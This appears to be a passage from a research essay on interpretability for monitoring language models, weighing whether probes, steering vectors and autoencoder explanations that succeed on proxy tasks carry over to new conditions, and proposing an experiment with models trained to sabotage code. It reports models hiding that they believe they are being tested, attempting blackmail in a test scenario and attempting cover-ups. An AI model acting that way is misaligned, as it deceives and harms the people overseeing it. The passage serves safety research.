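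A tool that generates hypotheses can also be useful before anyone has shown that its outputs are reliable, even if some are wrong, as long as someone tests them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This training does not directly reward true descriptions, but AI agents with the tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked such findings with independent methods.

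Even under the pragmatic position, some goals therefore require more than separation. Steering against evaluation awareness requires the claim that the model uses the representation. Lindsey also lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among the team's priorities. A monitor can flag an attempted cover-up by separation alone, but explaining why the model attempted it requires evidence that a different internal state would have led to a different action.

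### Does success on a proxy carry over?

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. For example, in the three-unit network with a spare copy of the label, monitors on a and b are equally accurate on the original inputs. But the monitor on b fails on prompts where b is always 0, even though the network still answers correctly.

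The audit of Sonnet 4.5 raises the same problem. Several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but, unlike others, did not lead it to attempt blackmail in a test scenario. Vectors that pass the same check can therefore have different effects on behaviour. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the hard part is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the loss of test awareness rather than from a side effect of the steering. Steering with vectors of the same size for unrelated concepts would help rule out such side effects.

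As evidence that success on a proxy can fail to carry over, Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Kantamneni and colleagues that probes on sparse autoencoder features fail under distribution shift. They argue that this was predictable because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion. The team had hoped such probes would generalise better than ordinary ones, and found that they mostly did not. Ordinary probes come with no guarantee about which variable they have found, so we can't tell from a tie between the two kinds of probe whether such a guarantee would help.

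Other probes have a mixed record on new inputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot probe failed when the instruction changed, while the probes in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* caught an unfamiliar type of error. Interventions can fail on new inputs too. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and steering vectors whose effects are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. Passing a use test on one set of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the result will hold on others.

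This evidence supports only part of the reply. It shows that success on one set of inputs is often a poor guide to success on another, but not that ruling out rival explanations would have predicted which signals transfer. Requiring researchers to rule them out is also too strict for a monitor whose operator can keep checking it against real outcomes. Naagarajan and Streif's recalibration restored their detector's performance without anyone knowing what the signal represents. The reply is most convincing when nobody can test the relevant conditions in advance, as with models that do not exist yet.

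### An experiment that would divide the two sides

The two sides agree on several points. Google DeepMind warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy, for example by building a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It tells them to ask what would happen on a different distribution. Joshi and colleagues accept that probes and steering vectors may be good enough for exploration. Neither side treats an autoencoder's reconstruction error as evidence of understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the network computes, which both sides could accept.

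The remaining dispute is about how to prepare for conditions that researchers can't test. One option is to try the signal on a wider range of proxy tasks. The other is to find out which variable the signal tracks and whether the model uses it. An experiment could compare them directly:

1. Train several models to have a known hidden behaviour, such as sabotaging code under certain conditions.
2. Build many monitors for each model, and keep those with nearly the same AUROC on the original proxy task.
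3. Give each monitor a transfer score, based on its performance on a few other kinds of input, and a causal score, based on how much more an edit to its signal changes the behaviour than a matched control does. Spend the same amount of computing and research time on each score.
4. Have a separate team choose new conditions without seeing either score, then measure how well each monitor performs.

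Causal testing would be worth doing for monitoring if, among monitors with the same transfer score, the causal score helped predict which ones would keep working. Otherwise, researchers would do better to spend their time on more varied proxy tasks.

The new conditions should include further training as well as new prompts. Training can change or erase an unused copy of a signal without making the model worse at its task, while a signal that the model depends on is more likely to survive. Further training is therefore the condition under which the causal score is most likely to predict something that the transfer score misses.
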